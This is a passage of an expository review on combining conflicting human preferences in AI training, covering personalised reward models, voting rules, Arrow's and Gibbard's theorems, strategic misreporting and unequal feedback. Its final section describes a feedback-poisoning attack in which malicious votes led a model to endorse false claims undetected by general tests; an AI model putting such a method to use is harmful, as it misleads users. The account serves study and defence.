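PLUS did much better than the other methods with new kinds of users, probably because it had learned to look for a favourite animal instead of memorising cats and dogs. The tests of helpfulness and other qualities exaggerate its advantage over pooling, because Nam and colleagues removed the cases on which all users agreed. With real people the advantage was only about three points, even though the method used five earlier conversations from each person. All the personalised methods did poorly on new PRISM users.

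The summaries can also guide a chatbot without further training. GPT-4o answered two prompts for each of 308 new PRISM users, with and without a PLUS summary. A reward model given the users' answers to a survey about their preferences chose the personalised version 72 percent of the time. The summaries therefore matched what people said they wanted in the survey, but the users did not judge the answers, so we don't know whether they would have liked the personalised ones better.

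Unlike a list of 512 numbers, a written summary also lets people see what the system has inferred about them. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit or delete parts of it, and removing sensitive information before training. But the summariser is trained to include whatever helps predict a person's choices, so leaving out sensitive facts may make the predictions less accurate. On a shared account, the summary would combine the tastes of both camps as if they belonged to one person, unless the assistant could first work out who was speaking.

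## Choosing a rule for balancing conflicting preferences

Suppose the assistant has learned who belongs to each camp and exactly how much each colleague values each restaurant. It still has to book one table for five people, so it needs a rule for balancing their preferences. Even in this small case, well-known rules lead to different choices of restaurant.

### Seven rules for one lunch

Each of three colleagues values A, B and C at 10, 4 and 0, and each of the other two values them at 0, 8 and 5. The table applies seven rules to these values.

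| Rule | A | B | C | Choice | What it protects | Whom it can sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of values | 30 | 28 | 10 | A | The group's total benefit | Anyone whose loss is smaller than the others' combined gain |
| Sum after rescaling each person's values to run from 0 to 1 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.25 | B | Equal weight for each person | People with unusually much at stake |
| Majority vote on each pair | Beats B and C, 3–2 | Beats only C, 5–0 | Beats neither | A | The larger side | A minority, however much it loses |
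| Borda count | 6 | 7 | 2 | B | Options that most people rank fairly high | A majority that agrees on its favourite |
| Value to the worst-off person | 0 | 4 | 0 | B | Whoever does worst | Everyone else, however much they could gain |
| Product of values | 0 | 4,096 | 0 | B | Everyone's chance of getting something | People who already do well, whose further gains count for less |
| Taking turns to choose | 3 weeks in 5 | 2 weeks in 5 | Never | A and B | Each person's share of the decisions | Whoever isn't choosing that week |

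The sum is higher for A because the three gains of 6 total 18, while the two losses of 8 total 16. A would win a majority vote even if the three colleagues only slightly preferred it.

The worst-off rule and the product both pick B, but they would give different results if there were a fourth restaurant, D, worth 3 to one member of the A camp and 10 to everyone else. The worst-off rule would still pick B, because D's lowest value is 3 and B's is 4, even though D has a total value of 43. The product would pick D, which has a product of 30,000, compared with 4,096 for B.

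Under turn-taking, members of the A camp average 7.6 a week and the other two average 3.2. The assistant can also apply the other rules to people's averages over many weeks instead of to a single meal. The worst-off rule then picks A two weeks in seven and B the rest, so everyone averages about 5.7. The product rule picks A one week in three, so the A camp averages 6 and the other two average 5.3. Repeated decisions therefore leave more room for compromise than a single one.

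Turn-taking itself does not allow for compromise, because whoever chooses picks their own favourite. If the two colleagues slightly preferred C to B, the group would alternate between A and C and never eat at B, the only place that everyone likes at least a little.

### Comparing values between people

Rescaling changes which option has the higher total without changing anyone's preferences. It divides the A camp's values by 10 and the B camp's by 8, so a point for the B camp now counts 25 percent more relative to a point for the A camp. Before rescaling, the A camp gains 3 × 6 = 18 points if A is chosen over B, and the B camp loses 2 × 8 = 16. Any increase above 12.5 percent in the B camp's relative weight is enough to change the decision from A to B.

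People's behaviour can't show which scale is right, because we can infer only the product β × value from their choices. Ratings have the same problem, since one person's 8 may mean as much as another's 10. Rescaling assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. This may be reasonable for lunch, but it gives a colleague who barely cares where they eat as much weight as one who feels ill after every meal at A.

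Summing people's scores requires a way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The worst-off rule requires a way to tell whether a score of 4 for one person is worse than a score of 8 for another. Majority voting, Borda and turn-taking use only rankings, so they avoid these comparisons but don't account for how strongly people feel.

If the assistant multiplies people's values together, the units don't matter, because doubling one person's values doubles the product for every restaurant. But the designer has to choose a zero point for each person, usually what they get if the group fails to agree. If failing to agree meant going hungry, which everyone valued at −30, the assistant would add 30 to each person's value before multiplying. Restaurant A would then win, by about 57.6 million to 56.8 million.

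### Arrow's theorem

Rules that use only rankings face a limit that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s. His theorem is the starting point of modern social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. As Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Arrow wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a group ranking and meets four conditions:

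- The group ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so if X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four.

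A reward model trained on pooled comparisons violates independence because it follows the Borda count. If C closes, A gets 3 Borda points and B gets 2, so A wins. B wins in the original example only because C is on the list, although nobody considers C the best place to eat. Rescaling also violates independence. Without C, each person's two remaining values become 0 and 1, and A wins 3 to 2.

Majority voting on each pair satisfies Arrow's independence condition but can produce inconsistent results, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. Systems that choose at random or take turns produce probabilities instead of a ranking. Systems that add up values use more information than Arrow allowed, but they need comparisons between people that can't be inferred from behaviour. Gârbacea (2026) notes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*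 that Arrow's theorem doesn't transfer directly to reward models, which produce numbers rather than rankings, and draws the weaker conclusion that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral.

Conitzer and colleagues recommend weakening independence, which leaves many rules to choose from. They give an example with 23 people and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| | 4 people | 4 people | 9 people | 4 people | 2 people |
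|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | X | X | Y | Z | Z |
| Second choice | Y | Z | Z | X | Y |
| Third choice | Z | Y | X | Y | X |

Z wins under the Borda count, with 25 points against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant run-off removes Z, which has the fewest first choices, and transfers its votes, so X beats Y by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the majority votes, which form a cycle: X beats Y 12–11, Y beats Z 13–10, and Z beats X 15–8. It drops the narrowest result, X's win over Y, so Y wins. Each option wins under one of the three rules, so the choice of rule determines the winner.

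### Stating the rule openly

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) suggests using conditions like Arrow's to audit systems that learn from many people, because these systems' training objectives often imply an unexamined rule for balancing preferences.

Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit voting step to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one version, several people rank the same answers to a prompt, a voting rule combines their rankings, and the reward model trains on the result. Another version predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer, then combines the predictions. Designers could then replace Borda with a rule they are prepared to defend. The first version needs several judgements of every prompt, and the second depends on accurate predictions. Conitzer and colleagues present the proposal as a research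 agenda and didn't test it.

An explicit rule also makes it easier to look for known defects. One is sensitivity to clones, which are options that people regard as nearly the same. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, 52 percent of a group want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48 percent at an Indian one. When the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its supporters split 26 to 26, and the Indian restaurant wins a vote that counts only first choices.

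Borda has this defect too. Suppose the assistant lists A's terrace and dining room separately, and everyone ranks the terrace just above the dining room. The terrace gets 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11 points and B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 9, so the group eats at A instead of B. Such near-duplicates are rare among restaurants, but a chatbot can easily produce five versions of the same answer.

### How much average value a method can lose

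*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average value a method can lose by learning only from comparisons. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method could deliver as little as half of the best achievable average value. Picking B instead of A for the lunch group loses little by this measure, since the ratio is 30/28, or about 1.07, but other groups can lose far more.

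Gölz and colleagues put everyone's values between 0 and 1 and assume that people follow the noisy-choice formula. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

This limit is 1.08 when β is 1, about 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. A β of 5 on this scale corresponds to the β of 0.5 used earlier for lunch values between 0 and 10.

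The limit rises with β because people who choose reliably reveal less about how much they care. Suppose β is 5 and 9.2 percent of people value one answer in a long list at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.04. The minority nearly always chooses its favourite, while the majority leans only slightly against it, so people split 50:50 overall on every pair of answers. The data therefore don't show which answer is special, even though its average value is 0.092 and that of each other answer is 0.036.

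A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a maximal lottery, which gives each option a probability of being picked. When people compare an option drawn from this lottery with one drawn from any other lottery, on average they prefer the first at least as often as the second. If one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery always picks it, so the lunch group would eat at A every week. In the 23-person example, where the majorities form a cycle, it picks X 27 percent of the time, Y 64 percent and Z 9 percent.

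Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback has a weaker guarantee. When it picks the Borda winner, its distortion is at most the square of the limit above, or about 6.4 when β is 5. But developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare each of two answers with a third that the model can hardly ever give. The reward model fits those frequent comparisons better than the rare ones between the first two answers, so it may rank those two in the wrong order.

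These results describe worst cases, so they don't show how much value today's chatbots lose. They also assume that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's. And a method can have low distortion while treating some people badly, as the maximal lottery does when it sends two colleagues to A every week.

Heymann (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems*, adapts a simple way of finding a maximal lottery while people use a system. It starts with an urn of balls, each of which stands for an option, and repeats these steps:

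1. The system draws two balls.
2. A randomly selected user picks the option they prefer.
3. The system replaces the losing ball with another ball for the winning option.

The system also occasionally adds a ball for a random option, so that no option disappears permanently. Under some technical assumptions, the mix of balls approaches the maximal lottery. Heymann replaces the urn with a small neural network that takes a description of the user and outputs the number of balls for each option, so users with the same description share an urn. If all five colleagues shared an urn, it would fill with A, but if the descriptions distinguished the camps, the B camp's urn would fill with B. The network produced the correct lotteries for two groups of simulated voters, but Heymann has not yet tested the idea at scale.

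### Sharing outcomes in proportion

Standard training and Nash learning both pick the majority's favourite every time, even when the majority is only 51 percent. If two people in a hundred change their minds, both methods always pick the other side's favourite instead. Kim and colleagues want the probability of picking each option to reflect the share of people who like it best.

Pairwise data usually can't determine those shares exactly, but they do set upper limits. Everyone whose favourite is A picks it in every comparison, so their share of the group can't exceed A's lowest share of choices against any rival. For the lunch group, the limits are 60 percent for A, 40 percent for B and 0 for C. The method sets the probabilities in proportion to these limits, which here gives the same result as taking turns but doesn't require a record of who chose what.

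The match is usually less exact. In the 23-person example, 35, 39 and 26 percent of people rank X, Y and Z first, but the method would pick them with probabilities of 28, 38 and 34 percent. Z gets a higher probability than its true share because its limit is well above that share.

Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some share and always pick an option that beats all the others. In the lunch group, for example, A beats both rivals, so always picking A would give the B camp no share. Their method therefore includes a setting that gradually shifts the rule from proportional choice towards the majority's favourite.

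They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. At the most proportional setting, each film's probability of being chosen was at least 49 percent of the share of people who liked it best, and people preferred the chosen film to a random one 60 percent of the time. At the least proportional setting, people preferred the chosen film 78 percent of the time, the same as with standard training, but some films with supporters were never chosen.

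The results for language models are less convincing. Kim and colleagues had an AI model simulate two groups of raters with different tastes and trained a small model on its choices. Their method was slightly more proportional than direct preference optimisation when the groups differed in expertise. It was no more proportional when they differed in how much information they wanted, and less proportional when they differed in style.

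Proportional choice suits decisions that a group makes often and whose possible outcomes are all acceptable. It would be a poor way to answer a medical question, since a tenth of users could get a false answer just because a tenth of raters believed it.

### Bridging rules

A bridging rule favours options that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, formerly Twitter, where volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. In *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026) analyse the core of the algorithm that decides which notes to show. Leaving aside constants such as how generous each rater is, it assumes that

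rating = q + u × v,

where q is the note's quality, u is the rater's ideological position and v is the note's leaning. A note that only one side likes gets a large v, while a note that both sides like gets a high q. The network displays notes whose estimated q is high enough.

If the A camp has position 1 and the B camp has position −1, the formula exactly fits all the colleagues' restaurant ratings in the lunch table.

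| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning, v | 5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Quality, q, with neutral halfway between the camps | 5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Quality, q, with neutral at the average colleague's position | 6 | 5.6 | 2 |

B has the highest quality if the neutral position is halfway between the camps. But one camp has three people and the other has two, so the average position is 0.2. If we treat 0.2 as neutral instead, the qualities equal the group's average values and A has the highest quality. Both choices of neutral position predict exactly the same ratings.

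Gamba and colleagues prove that the same ratings are consistent with either quality ordering of any two notes with different leanings. Subtracting a number g from every rater's position u and adding gv to every note's quality q, where v is the note's leaning, leaves all the ratings unchanged, because (q + gv) + (u − g)v = q + uv. Some choice of g will reverse the order of the two notes. So no algorithm can recover quality from ratings alone, however many ratings it has, unless someone decides which position counts as neutral.

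In practice, the neutral point is a side effect of the algorithm's penalty on large parameters, a common way to stop a model from fitting noise. Gamba and colleagues show that under simplifying assumptions, such as no link between a note's quality and its leaning, this penalty puts the neutral point somewhere between true neutrality and the average rater's position. In simulations with 101 raters and 100 notes, small shifts in the average rater's position moved the neutral point about half as far. If most volunteers lean one way, notes that lean the same way will therefore rank too high.

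The researchers used simulated ratings and left out the filters the real system adds, so the size of this bias on the network itself is unknown. The proof about ratings still holds if the formula describes them correctly.

Gamba and colleagues suggest fixing the neutral point with outside information, such as notes that experts have assessed or a record of which notes cite sources. Another option is to require high ratings from both camps. If the assistant required at least a 4 from each, only B would qualify.

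### Personalising instead of balancing

All these rules assume that people have to share an outcome, but most chatbot users don't have to. Gârbacea argues that language models should learn each person's preferences instead of combining them. If 60 percent of users want direct answers and 40 percent want caveats, a personalised model can give both groups what they want. Personalisation also avoids the problem of comparing values between people, because it never weighs one person's gain against another's loss.

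*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides evidence of how much people's wishes differ. It analyses what the 1,500 people in the PRISM collection wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. One researcher coded every answer against a list of about 50 values. Truthfulness appeared in 49 percent of answers, and no other value appeared in as many as a quarter.

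Even people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, others wanted to hear every side of an issue so they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views that they thought chatbots suppressed. A system that defers to experts will disappoint the last group no matter how accurate it is.

People disagreed openly about other values. Among the 15 percent who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to, 33 percent didn't, and the rest had mixed views. Among the 11 percent who mentioned restrictions on what AI can say, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent objected. Many wishes also came with conditions that a comparison of two answers can't record, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked".

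The percentages are rough, so the study is better evidence that people disagree than of how many hold each view. The answers averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. A second person who coded a tenth of the answers agreed only moderately with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.49). All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and few were from Africa or South America.

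A system that knows little about each user can still adapt to broad groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study users who belong to several overlapping groups, such as parents and people who work from home. Their method keeps a lottery for each group and gives each user a blend of their groups' lotteries. The method guarantees every group the same limit on distortion that Nash learning guarantees only for the whole population.

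They tested it with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person for training, then measured each group's distortion with other people's ratings. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when everyone got a coffee at random. Nash learning served the population as a whole better than random choice did, but it served several groups worse. The researchers had looked at some of the data before choosing the groups, and deliberately included some with unusual tastes, so the new method's advantage might be smaller for other groups. The method also can't help much when people's groups are unrelated to their tastes.

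### Decisions that still need one answer

Personalisation would solve the lunch problem if the colleagues were willing to split up. Three would go to A and two to B, for a total value of 46 instead of 30. But they want to eat together, and the table doesn't include the value of that. Conitzer and colleagues use a similar example to explain why a group might split, and why splitting can be a mistake. They add that some institutions can't split. A national government that adopts one AI system for all its citizens has to decide how that system behaves. Separate systems with different goals could also come into conflict.

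A personalised system also needs a default way to treat people until it has more data about them, because new users have no history and many people never change their settings. Choosing that default means balancing the preferences of people the system can't yet tell apart, and the choice affects more people than any one person's settings do.

Effects on other people are the hardest case. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation needs limits and proposes three categories. Systems can freely adapt tone, length and format to each user. They can adapt on sensitive or value-laden topics if there are safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to third parties should stay the same for everyone.

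There are good reasons to keep accuracy on that list. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations. Twelve contained factual claims by the chatbot. Nine of those 12 included at least one error, and in two the user chose the answer with the most errors. Another user dismissed correct information about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. A model that learned from these choices would make more of the errors that users had failed to notice.

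But the PRISM participants disagreed most on some of the matters that Gârbacea wants to keep the same for everyone, such as what counts as truth and which restrictions are justified. Loosening restrictions for one person can expose someone else to harm, so the two can't each have their own rule. Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation whose results people can contest. If people still disagree after deliberating, they will need a balancing rule to decide.

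## Handling misleading behaviour and unequal participation

The balancing rules in the previous section rely on what people seem to want. Once people notice that their behaviour affects the choice of restaurant, some have a reason to behave differently. Others say so little that the assistant learns almost nothing about them.

### How pretending can pay

Suppose the assistant rescales each person's values to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up, so that B wins by 3.2 to 3. Each of the three people who prefer A contributes 0.4 to B's total. One of them starts pretending that B is worthless, groaning whenever it comes up and leaving most of the meal. The assistant infers a value of 0 instead of 0.4, B's total falls to 2.8, and A wins. The person who pretended gets a lunch worth 10 to them instead of 4, while the two colleagues who prefer B go from 8 to 0. Those two can't counter this by exaggerating,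 because the assistant already assigns them a value of 1 for B and 0 for A.

People can manipulate other rules in different ways. Under the Borda count, B beats A by 7 points to 6, but if two members of the A camp pretend to like C better than B, B drops to 5 points and A wins. Without rescaling, A has the higher total, 30 to 28, but one member of the B camp can reverse this by acting as though B were worth 11 to them instead of 8. Nothing limits this kind of exaggeration, so the A camp can respond by exaggerating more.

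There is good evidence that people adapt their behaviour to algorithms. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave a custom music player to 750 people, half of whom expected personalised recommendations at the end. After a normal listening session, everyone read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned and then listened again. People who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time. Those who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't, which suggests participants weren't just trying to please the researchers. Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on the platforms they normally use. Some ignore songs they like so that they won't get too many similar ones.

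These listeners were mostly helping an algorithm learn their own taste, and the results affected nobody else. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many people would mislead a system when doing so would disadvantage their colleagues. But its findings are a problem for designers who publish their balancing rule so that people can dispute it, since people can also use the published rule to work out which behaviour to fake.

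### Gibbard's theorem

In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that changing the rule can't fully solve this problem. He asked which rules give every person a best way to act that doesn't depend on what the others do. If people may have any preferences, three or more outcomes are possible and the rule doesn't use chance, the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed person decides. With just two outcomes, a majority vote also works, because voting against your favourite can never help you. In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. The only ones that give everyone such a best way to act are lotteries over rules in which a single person chooses and rules in which only two outcomes are possible.

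The lunch assistant could satisfy the theorem by drawing a name each week and booking that person's favourite. Nobody would gain by pretending, but the method would rule out compromise, as taking turns does. A rule that always books the best compromise will reward pretending for at least some combinations of tastes. The theorem doesn't show how common those combinations are, or whether people would recognise them. The colleague who faked a dislike of B had to guess that the totals were close. If A had been far behind, the group would still have eaten at B, and the colleague would have gained nothing by leaving a decent meal unfinished.

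### Assistance games with several principals

In the assistance games of the first section, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends these games to one robot and several people, each with a private reward function. The people act first, which gives the robot evidence about their rewards. The robot then acts to maximise a combination of those rewards, such as their sum. Each person cares about what they get from their own actions and from the robot's. Each also wants the robot to favour them, whereas a person alone with the robot would want to teach it as accurately as possible.

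A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, shows how easily a person can mislead a common type of learning algorithm, which looks for behaviour that matches the average features of everyone's demonstrations. For example, suppose a robot cooks one curry for two people and aims for the average spice level of what they order. One person orders a 2 and the other likes a 6. If the second person orders honestly, they get a 4, but if they order a 10, they get the 6 they wanted. The researchers' program found such exaggerated demonstrations very quickly in a small simulated world, so it isn't safe to assume that effective lies are hard to work out.

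However, the person who orders a 10 may have to eat it. The "bandit apprentice" game in the first of the two papers models this drawback. Its name comes from bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. In each round, the robot either lets one person choose an option or chooses one itself. It sees what the person picked but not how much they liked it. People already know what every option is worth to them, so they choose in order to collect rewards and to influence the robot. To study honesty, Fickinger and colleagues let every person choose T times before the robot makes one choice for everybody.

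In the lunch version, each colleague first eats alone T times. The assistant notes where each person went most often and then books the restaurant that is the favourite of the most people. To make the assistant record a false favourite, someone has to eat somewhere they like less on at least half of those days. If Δ is the difference in value between their best and second-best restaurants, this costs them at least TΔ/2. They can gain at most R, the value of their favourite, because the pretence affects only one shared lunch. Lying therefore never pays if

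T > 2R / Δ.

The A camp has an R of 10 and a Δ of 6, so four solo lunches are enough. The B camp has an R of 8 and a Δ of 3, and needs six. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which concerns people who care only about the final outcome, not the lunches along the way.

Fickinger and colleagues generalise this in the follow-up paper. They call an arrangement collegial if people get a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions. Suppose each person makes one choice for themselves and cares w times as much about it as about the robot's choice. If no option is worth more than M to anyone, and everyone's best option beats their next best by at least γ, a person who chooses falsely loses at least wγ and gains at most M. Everyone therefore does best by choosing honestly if w is greater than M/γ, whatever rule the robot uses to combine their choices. In the lunch group, M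 is 10 and γ is 3, so this holds if each person's own lunch matters to them more than about 3.3 times as much as the shared one.

Smaller weights also help. For example, three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two vote for this person's second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for the second choice secures 0.4. But if the voter also receives whatever they vote for, the honest vote is worth 0.83 in total and the vote for the second choice is worth 0.80. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that a third of all possible sets of values allow manipulation when a vote has no direct consequences for the voter. When the voter's own choice matters as much as the group's, the proportion falls to a ninth.

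### Where costly demonstrations fall short

The robot may learn too little even from honest choices. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person ever picks it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose that each person receives an option only the first time they choose it, so that they work down their list. An option gets one point from each person who takes it first, half a point from each who takes it second, a third of a point from each who takes it third, and so on. The robot then picks an option with a probability proportional to its points. There is also a 50 percent chance that the procedure ends early with a random choice. The procedure limits how badly the group can do, but the lunch assistant would book C, which has by far the lowest total value, 28 percent of the time.

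Several of the assumptions rarely hold in everyday use. People lose almost nothing by groaning or giving a thumbs-down, so these reactions don't have the consequences that keep people honest. Colleagues who always eat together have no private choices for the assistant to observe, and someone who likes a quick sandwich alone may want a very different lunch with friends. A new colleague doesn't yet know what each restaurant is worth to them. The bandit game also makes everyone's values add up to the same total, which avoids the problem of comparing one person's gain with another's loss.

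It is even harder to ensure that people's own choices matter enough compared with the system's. If the assistant uses what it has learned to book 50 shared lunches instead of one, a lie can be worth 50 times as much, and the B camp needs 267 solo lunches instead of six. A chatbot that answers millions of requests based on a few votes per person is much further from meeting the collegial condition.

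Fickinger and colleagues apply their idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from tweets, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had read people's work accounts, where people face consequences for offensive remarks. That is plausible, but people also withhold some honest opinions at work.

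### What strategyproof learning gives up

When honesty has no natural reward, designers can look for a strategyproof method, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k people who each compare n pairs of outputs. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, but people may answer as though they had different weights. The paper proves that, in the worst case, a single strategic person can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

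They also use Gibbard's theorem to prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest achievable average value. Suppose each of the five colleagues has a different favourite restaurant, worth 10 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all five value a sixth restaurant at 9. Choosing any one person's favourite gives a total of 10, while choosing the sixth restaurant gives 45. As the sixth restaurant's value to each person approaches 10, the first total approaches a fifth of the second.

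Losses on real preferences are smaller. Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real choices to estimate how much total value a system would lose by following one randomly chosen person. The loss was 16 percent for decisions about who should receive a kidney, 26 percent for chatbot answers, 31 percent for distributing donated food and 42 percent for trolley problems, which ask whose lives to save in an accident. The loss was larger where majorities were narrower.

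Their paper also describes a way to discourage lying without following a single person. If every request has two possible answers, the system can hold a separate majority vote on each request. This is strategyproof as long as people's values add up across requests and their votes don't affect which requests come up later. The lunch group could vote between two restaurants each week, though whoever picked the two would have a lot of power.

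Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that leaves a small incentive to lie in exchange for better results:

1. The system estimates each person's feature weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of everyone's weights.
3. It picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

The median makes exaggeration mostly pointless. If the colleagues give quietness weights of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, the mean is 4 and the median is 3. If the last person falsely reports 80, the mean rises to 18.4 but the median stays at 3. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the result approaches the highest achievable average as the numbers of people and comparisons both grow.

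These guarantees hold only if the system can set each feature independently, but quiet restaurants are often expensive, and a thorough answer can't also be short. The median protects against exaggeration, but it also ignores strong feelings in a minority. If three colleagues don't care about noise and two give quietness a weight of 10, the median is 0, so a hard-of-hearing colleague gets no help. The proportional method from the previous section is a different compromise. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that under this method each group does best by naming its true favourite and can gain only a limited amount by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

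Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. Economists' best-known scheme, the VCG mechanism, charges each person for the loss their preferences impose on the others. If the lunch values were in euros and A won, each member of the A camp would pay 4, because without that member B would win and the other four would get 24 in total instead of 20. A member of the B camp who exaggerated enough to make B win would gain 8 but pay 10. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies this approach to learning from comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses peer prediction, which pays people according to how their answers compare with other people's. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many settings. Charging co-workers for their opinions would also favour whoever can most easily afford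 it.

### When some people give more feedback than others

Data can misrepresent a group even if everyone is honest. Suppose the two colleagues who prefer B each give three times as much feedback as the other three. There are then six comparisons in favour of B for every three in favour of A, which reverses the majority. If these two also supply two-thirds of the comparisons for the other pairs, a reward model trained on the pooled data gives A the same score as C, although three of the five colleagues like A best.

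Wojtowicz and colleagues compare pooled training with a lottery over raters, which gives a way to measure this influence. Each rater's chance of being drawn equals their share of the comparisons, which here is a third for each member of the B camp and a ninth for each member of the A camp. A company that trains on pooled feedback therefore gives more influence to users who submit more comparisons, without deciding to.

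In practice, most people don't rate an assistant's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat assistant for programmers for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of the assistant's roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. These ratings came from about 120 conversations, so even if each conversation belonged to a different person, at least two thirds of the users never gave a rating. The study also estimated satisfaction from the mood of users' follow-up messages, which covered far more of the conversations.

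The few who do respond may differ from those who don't, or may respond only on unusual occasions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate very good and very bad answers. It therefore uses the ratings to follow trends over time but doesn't treat their overall rates as typical of Claude's users.

A designer also has to decide how to interpret a missing reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that Meta trained on the "Love" reactions that users can leave on its chatbot's answers. Each of the million training examples records only whether the user left a reaction, so a user who never reacts contributes only negative examples. The researchers raised the share of examples with a reaction to 10 percent, but this did not correct the imbalance between people who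 react often and people who never do.

Reweighting can correct for differences in how much people say. If each comparison from the B camp gets a weight of one third, the totals return to three for A and two for B. This requires a record of who said what, and it can't help someone who gives no feedback. If one member of the B camp is silent, the assistant could count the other twice, but it would be guessing that the two agree.

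Large weights also make the estimates noisier. Suppose half of a population supplies 90 of 100 comparisons and the other half supplies 10. To give the halves equal influence, each of those 10 must count nine times as much as each of the 90. The 100 comparisons are then worth only about 36 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula from survey statistics, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). Asking quieter people a few direct questions would help more than giving extra weight to the little they have said.

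Personalisation doesn't remove the problem either. *PAFO* (2026) finds that even reward models given information about each user are less accurate for people whose preferences are rare in the training data. It attributes this to a training objective that averages over all examples, so common preferences have the most influence on what the model learns.

Some methods choose whom to ask, but for a different purpose. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that picks the person whose answer should improve the reward estimate most. This is sometimes a person who makes more mistakes. People mix up options more often when the options are close in value, so their mistakes reveal how close the options are. But the method assumes that everyone shares one reward function and that the system already knows how reliable each person is.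 In the lunch group, it would treat the B camp's preference as a mistake.

### Poisoned feedback and limits per person

Some people give feedback in order to damage a system or spread a falsehood. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attacker who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. A small open model was trained on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10 percent of them from the attacker. In a two-choice test, the model picked a false claim about an invented animal 5 percent of the time before training and 65 percent of the time afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that ran only such tests wouldn't have noticed the attack.

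The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent without an attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary votes mostly concern other topics and so don't cancel the malicious ones. If so, a larger user base gives less protection than one might expect.

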